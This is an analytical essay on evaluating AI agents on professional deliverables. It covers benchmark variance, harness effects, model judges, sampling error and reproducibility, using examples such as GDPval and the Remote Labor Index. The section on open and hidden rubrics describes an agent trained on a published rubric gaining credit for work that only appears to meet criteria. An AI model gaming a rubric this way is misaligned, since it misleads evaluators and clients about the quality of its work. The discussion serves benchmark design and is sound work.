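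An agent can record a change in one place and leave the old information in another. In a financial project, a client corrected a payment from CNY 48.4 million to CNY 42.5 million. The model GLM 5.2 recorded the correction in a note but left the old amount in the schedule that feeds the calculations, so the spending plan was still CNY 5.9 million too high. In an interior design project, DeepSeek recorded that a chest of drawers would replace a dressing table, but its list of decisions still included keeping the dressing table. The museum would have the same problem if it extended the exhibition and the agent updated the poster but not the booking page.

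The drop in scores is harder to interpret than these examples. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of keeping a project coherent, but the systems did worst on the quality of individual files, averaging 38.1 to 65.7, compared with 50.9 to 73.0 on agreement between files and 56.1 to 74.3 on acceptance. The extra requirements for the package therefore don't seem to explain the drop. Files may have gone out of date as new information arrived. The 1,150 of 3,828 subtask criteria that were reused for the final files may also have been harder than the rest. Scoring the same criteria at both points would help distinguish these explanations.

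The final packages also differed from the "polished but wrong" pattern. Their average scores across the systems were 75.8 for completeness, 58.7 for correctness, 57.1 for professionalism and 54.4 for usability. If the criteria are about equally demanding, the typical package contained most of what the client asked for but was neither very polished nor ready to use.

Experts agreed with the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 93.3% of 478 decisions. The check covered only three projects, all by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as the judge, so it provides less assurance about the other systems' scores.

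### From a high score to an automated job

People often read a high score as a sign that agents can take over a job. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The score reflects how good the work is.
2. The tasks represent the tasks in the job.
3. The agent would do as well in ordinary conditions as in the test.
4. Work that matches a professional's on average is good enough to rely on.
5. The job consists of such tasks.

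**A score may not reflect quality**, because polish and judging errors could both raise the score of bad work. Having several experts grade each result, as GDPval did, is the best answer to this problem, but it doesn't remove a preference that most graders share, such as a liking for attractive slides.

For now, a GDPval score applies only to self-contained work on a computer. GDPval leaves out work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, private personal data, specialised company software or communication with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues can reply that they covered most of the official work activities in each occupation, and that later versions could add what is missing. Until someone tests agents on the missing tasks, it's unclear whether they would do worse on them.

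GPT-5's difficulty with shorter prompts and the stale files in DeliverBench both suggest that test conditions differ from ordinary ones. METR points out that agents in benchmarks don't get the feedback that human developers normally get. This is a good reason not to treat a low score as a permanent limit, but a weaker reason to trust a high one, since DeliverBench's agents received feedback and often failed to apply it throughout the project.

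**Matching a professional is good enough.** An average can hide rare disasters. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its GDPval comparisons, and if the 3% of losses rated catastrophic is typical, up to 18 of every 1,000 deliverables would be catastrophic. Someone therefore has to check the work, which takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed if an expert reviews one attempt by the model and redoes the job when it isn't good enough:

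expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

On average, people took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's work. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, so it needed about 4.5 minutes. It won 39% of the time, so an expert who reviews its work and redoes the task when it doesn't win would need an average of 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would be slower than working alone. Even if GPT-5 won every time, the expert would be only 3.6 times as fast unless the reviews became shorter.

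The best reply is that the calculation leaves out professionals' own mistakes and employers' checks on their work, as the researchers acknowledge. It also treats all losing work as unusable, although experts found much of GPT-5's acceptable. A fair comparison would also need the professionals' rate of catastrophic errors.

A score on individual tasks does not show whether an agent can do a whole job. The Decoder notes that jobs are more than a series of separate tasks. A museum's designer, for example, might notice that the fact sheet omits an entrance, persuade the sponsor to accept a smaller logo and take responsibility if the wrong date goes to print, none of which appears in the finished poster.

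An employer can need fewer people without automating a whole job. If agents took over work that fills 40% of ten designers' time, six designers could do the rest, provided it was easy to share out. This would support the claim that agents reduce demand for designers, which is different from the claim that an agent can do a designer's job.

The last premise matters less for freelance work, where the client buys a finished project. Claude Fable 5's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index is therefore closer to a direct estimate of the share of projects clients could hand over, at least for the kinds of project in the index. A museum that commissions one poster a year needs to know whether the agent can make that poster and any changes the museum requests after seeing the draft.

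## Whether a result can be repeated

*Reproducibility* is how closely the results match when the same people, or others, repeat an evaluation. Suppose the museum tries two design agents in March and prefers the first, but prefers the second when it repeats the test in June. The agents may have made different choices, or a developer may have updated one of the models. The office computer may have been missing a font. The curator, who liked the first agent's posters, may have been away for the second test. Unless the museum recorded these details, it can't tell why the result changed.

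Coding and question-answering benchmarks have some of the same problems:

| What can change | Deliverables | Software tests | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices in each run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The harness, budget and model version | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less if the model uses no tools |
| The software that displays or runs the work | Fonts, browsers, file converters | Versions of programming tools | No |
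| The model judge | Often | Rarely | Sometimes, to recognise different wordings |
| The human graders | Often | No | No |
| The sample of tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests and answer keys remove most of the variation in grading, but none of the variation in what the agent does.

### The same agent, run again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six combinations of model and harness ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. A combination's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Even with the temperature set to 0, the standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points.

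A standard formula gives the number of runs that each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

runs ≈ 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same two run counts from the experiment's own analysis.

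Scores on a single task can vary far more between runs than average scores do. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office jobs in business software, such as processing an expense claim. On that job, Qwen scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while Gemini scored 0.10 and 0.70 in the same two runs, so either model could look much better depending on the run. Doubao's score was consistent but low, at 0.10 in all three runs.

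*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the *intraclass correlation*, which compares the variation between tasks with the variation between runs of the same task:

intraclass correlation = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance between runs)

If the variance in difficulty between the museum's briefs is 0.06, and the variance between repeated attempts at one brief is 0.02, the figure is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. A low figure would be a reason to pay for more runs of each brief. Many benchmarks don't include the repeated runs needed to calculate it. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs each model once on each GDPval-AA task.

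### How much the harness matters

Published results seem to disagree about harnesses. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Developers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as real advances in a model, and a 9.5-point gap between harnesses could easily hide a gain of that size.

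*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a result from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable outcomes, in which the choice of harness mattered less than the choice of model. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. The ratio of these ranges, 3.4, overstates the difference a little, because twelve scores usually spread further than five. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, models differ about 2.5 times as much as harnesses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyzed many benchmarks and found that the range for models was 5.2 times the range for harnesses.

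Both findings can be true, because a harness may suit one model and hamper another, and an average over many models hides this. The choice of model usually matters more, but the ranking of two models with similar scores can still depend on the harness. I expect harnesses to matter more for posters and 3D models than for code, because they determine whether an agent can see its work, but none of these comparisons tests that.

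### What changed on the Remote Labor Index

Nearly everything around the models changed while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was rising from 2.5% to 15.8%:

| | Original runs | July 2026 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | OpenHands or Scale AI's computer-use harness, for most models | Claude Code or Codex, with added control of a desktop |
| Software | Command line or desktop, with image, speech and video generators | Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications |
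| Time per project | Often an hour | Up to 24 hours |
| Budget cap per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Second agent as critic | No | Yes |

The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 a higher cap because its developer charges more per token, so $150 doesn't buy three times as much work. The Center wanted most projects to finish before the money ran out. But the critic can send work back until the budget is gone, and the Center found that the extra spending improved the deliverables, though it hasn't yet measured by how much.

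Even in 2025, results differed between harnesses. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two harnesses and got 1.7% with a command line and 0.8% with a screen, mouse and keyboard. The difference is only four projects against two, so it may be luck. They reported the higher score, which is reasonable for showing what a model can do, but picking the better of two noisy results pushes scores up slightly.

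Running an older model with the new tools and budget would help estimate how much they raised scores. Opus 4.6 previously scored 4.2%, which is 11.6 points below Fable 5. If it scored 8% under the new conditions, the tools and budget would account for roughly 4 of those points, assuming they helped both models equally. At $50 per project, the run would cost at most $12,000, plus grading.

### A model's name doesn't identify the model

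When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's software screened every prompt for certain subjects, including biology, cybersecurity and AI engineering. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Claude Code, the older Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Through Anthropic's API, Fable 5 refused flagged prompts, and the evaluator could choose whether to send them to Opus 4.8.

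That choice could change the score considerably. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Both scores are legitimate. A buyer might want the first because it reflects what customers get, while a researcher studying Fable 5 itself would want neither. Posters and animations probably trigger the filter less often than science questions, but an evaluator still has to check the logs.

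Repeating a test also requires knowing the model's settings and version, because both can affect its score. On the GDPval-AA leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 1830 points with its effort setting at "Max" and 1753 at "Xhigh", the next level down. At that gap, the judges would prefer the work done at "Max" about 61% of the time. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 1746, which is 146 points above the version that anchors the scale.

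### Files that look different on another computer

Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of GDPval's 220 public tasks from automated grading. The grader has no internet access, so it can't judge a task that involves finding music online. It can run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks, and it has trouble with sounds other than speech.

It also lacks some fonts. For common ones it has substitutes with letters of exactly the same width, such as Liberation Sans for Arial, so line breaks don't move. Without such a substitute, the layout can change. Suppose the title of the museum's poster is 270 mm wide in a 275 mm text box. In a font 4% wider, it would be 281 mm wide, so the last word would drop to a second line and might cover the dates. The grader would then see a fault that isn't in the designer's file.

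Differences in how files display could bias the comparison as well as add noise. Patwardhan and colleagues mention missing fonts in the professionals' files. OpenAI's agents used the same software packages as the grader, so their files were more likely to look as intended. Nobody has measured whether this helped them.

Excluding 12 of the 220 tasks also makes the overall score uncertain. If an agent won or tied on 60% of the other 208, its score on all 220 could be anywhere from 57% to 62%. The excluded tasks aren't a random sample, since they involve sound, web access and unusual software, where an agent may be especially weak.

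Specifying the display helps make results repeatable. Ouyang and colleagues freeze each submission and inspect every website in windows of 1,440 by 900 and 390 by 844 pixels. They also separate faults in the work from faults in the evaluation software, and leave a task unscored if they can't resolve an evaluation failure. Otherwise, a crash in the judge's browser could count against the agent.

### Sampling error on 240 projects

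Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects. A different set of projects would have given a different number, and a simple formula estimates by how much:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.158 and n = 240, the margin of error is 4.6 points either way, which gives a range of about 11% to 20%. The earlier range of 12% to 21% comes from the Wilson method, which is more accurate for low success rates.

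Results would vary less if the test were repeated on the *same* projects. Suppose 20 projects succeed every time, 36 succeed half the time and the rest always fail. The average is still 38 successes, but about 95% of repeats would give between 32 and 44, or 13% to 18%. This narrower range is suited to checking whether another laboratory has reproduced the result, and the wider one to predicting how Fable 5 would do on new projects of the same kind.

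GPT-5.5's 6.25% and Opus 4.8's 8.33% are 15 and 20 successes, which are too close to rank the two agents confidently, however much their successes overlap. Both agents attempted the same projects, so only projects where one succeeded and the other failed can separate them. The evidence for Opus 4.8 would be strongest if it succeeded on all 15 projects where GPT-5.5 did, plus five more. Two equally good agents would produce a split as lopsided as 5–0 about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% standard. If the agents had ten successes in common, the split would be 10–5, and equally good agents would produce one at least that lopsided 30% of the time.

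Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better supported. Even if they had no successes in common, chance would produce a split as uneven as 38–20 less than 3% of the time. This calculation does not account for the difference in their budgets.

Missing results can matter as much as sampling error. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported the early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 when 22 projects were still ungraded. Those projects could have raised the full score to as much as 23.8%, which readers couldn't have known from the percentage alone.

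### What human grading costs

GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model take over an hour each, so one person would need about a full working year to do them. They would cost about $119,000 at an assumed $60 an hour.

Grading the Remote Labor Index is much cheaper. Three evaluators each spend an average of 11.4 minutes per project, which for 240 projects comes to 137 hours, or about $8,200 at the same rate. Running the agents can cost more than that. But evaluators could work quickly in 2025 partly because so much of the agents' work was obviously bad, and better work will take longer to judge.

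Making nine comparisons on each GDPval task gives less than nine times as much information about the agent as making one. For a win-or-tie rate near 50%, 1,980 independent comparisons would have a margin of error of 2.2 points. If every comparison on a task always had the same result, the margin would be 6.6 points, the same as for 220 independent comparisons. The true margin is between the two. OpenAI could instead make one comparison on each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set. This would take a third less time and have a margin of about 2.7 points, but it wouldn't show how often graders disagree or how much an agent varies between runs.

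### Repeatable judges and trusted people

A model judge can grade thousands of files overnight, and anyone with the same model, prompt and files can repeat the grading. Human graders are slower, and the same people may not be available next year. Results from public voting sites such as Design Arena are especially hard to repeat, since both the voters and the entrants change over time.

However, a repeatable result can still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. The judge for the Remote Labor Index inflated newer agents' success rates to more than double the correct figures, and running it again would have repeated the error. Results can also stop being repeatable if a company withdraws the judge model, because nobody can then grade a new agent on the old scale.

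A compromise is to use the judge to choose which projects people check. The judge accepted 45 of Opus 4.8's projects (18.8%) and rejected 195. People could check the 45 it accepted and a random 45 of those it rejected. With three evaluators per project, this would take 51 hours instead of 137. But even if people found no good work in the rejected sample, the judge could still have missed as many as 11 good projects among the 195. That is a large uncertainty, since people accepted only 20 of Opus 4.8's projects. The method therefore saves a lot of time only when a rough estimate is enough.

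### Properties that few benchmarks test

In their August 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues list five properties of an agent that an average score doesn't measure and that need tests of their own:

- **Reliability**: how much results vary when nothing changes
- **Robustness**: how well the agent copes when a tool fails or conditions change
- **Efficiency**: what it costs to reach a given level of success
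- **Controllability**: whether the agent correctly handles new goals, interruptions and approvals
- **Update stability**: whether a new version breaks what used to work

Only three of the 18 representative evaluation protocols they compare test any of these five properties. AgenticVBench tests reliability, while Mr. Dre and AuthorBench, a benchmark of spatial work such as 3D scenes, test controllability. None tests the other three.

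Wang and colleagues chose three protocols for each of six kinds of work, favouring influential ones, and used strict definitions, so this isn't an estimate for all benchmarks. But it identifies a gap that matters to anyone who uses an agent regularly. If the museum subscribes to a design service for a year, the underlying model will probably be updated several times, and a score from before the first update won't show whether the booking page will still work after the last.

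### What to fix and what to publish

Wang and colleagues divide the choices behind an evaluation into the task set, the metrics, the run configuration and the plan for analysis. For deliverables, the files and the judging need particular care:

| | Fix before the test | Publish with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Briefs, input files and starting conditions | How many the agent attempted, and why any are missing |
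| Agent | Model version, harness, tools, effort, budget and stopping rule | Time and cost, with any refusals or substitute models |
| Display | Fonts, browser, window sizes and file converters | The deliverables, or at least images of them |
| Judging | Rubric, judge version, prompts and instructions to graders | Individual verdicts, disagreements and a check against people |
| Analysis | Number of runs, and rules for ties and failures | Margin of error, variation between runs and results by type of work |

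The deliverables are the most useful thing to keep, because when a judge changes, evaluators can have the old and new judges grade the same files. If the new judge scores last year's posters four points higher than the old one did, readers will know not to credit this year's agents with those four points.

It also helps to change one thing at a time. For version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis changed only how it calculates ratings. The ratings shifted but the order stayed largely the same, so the shift didn't mean that agents had improved. GDPval-AA is harder to compare across versions because a DeepSeek model at 1600 points has replaced its human anchor, which systems-analysis.ru puts at about 1000. A rise of several hundred points between the two versions could be entirely due to the change in scale.

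### Open and hidden rubrics

Publishing everything would make an evaluation easiest to check, but it would also let developers train agents on the rubric. If a poster rubric gives credit for listing sources, an agent trained on it might add a block of tiny references to every poster, even one for a children's party that doesn't need them. This would raise its score while making its posters worse. Leaked software tests and answer keys cause the same problem, but with a rubric, an agent can also get credit for work that only appears to meet a criterion.

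Hiding the rubric has drawbacks too. Outsiders can't find mistakes in it the way OpenAI's engineers found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. An agent may also fail because nobody told it what the client wanted. The brief should therefore state the requirements, and only the detailed standards for judging quality should stay hidden.

Even hidden material doesn't stay completely private. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the briefs there. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, declined to do its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days. A model judge adds another risk because it has to receive the rubric, and its developer may also make one of the agents under test.

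Most benchmark designers publish some of their materials and keep the rest private. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts, judge settings and a small example set for AA-Briefcase, but keeps the scored tasks private. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety do much the same with the Remote Labor Index, publishing ten of the projects and the code for their grading platform. Outsiders can therefore examine the method but can't reproduce the score.

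Comparing an agent's public and private results can show whether it has trained on the public tasks, if there are enough public tasks. An agent that succeeds on 15.8% of projects should succeed on one or two of the ten public ones. It would have to succeed on five for luck to be an unlikely explanation. A public set of 50 would make a much smaller advantage detectable, but would leave only 190 projects for calculating the score.
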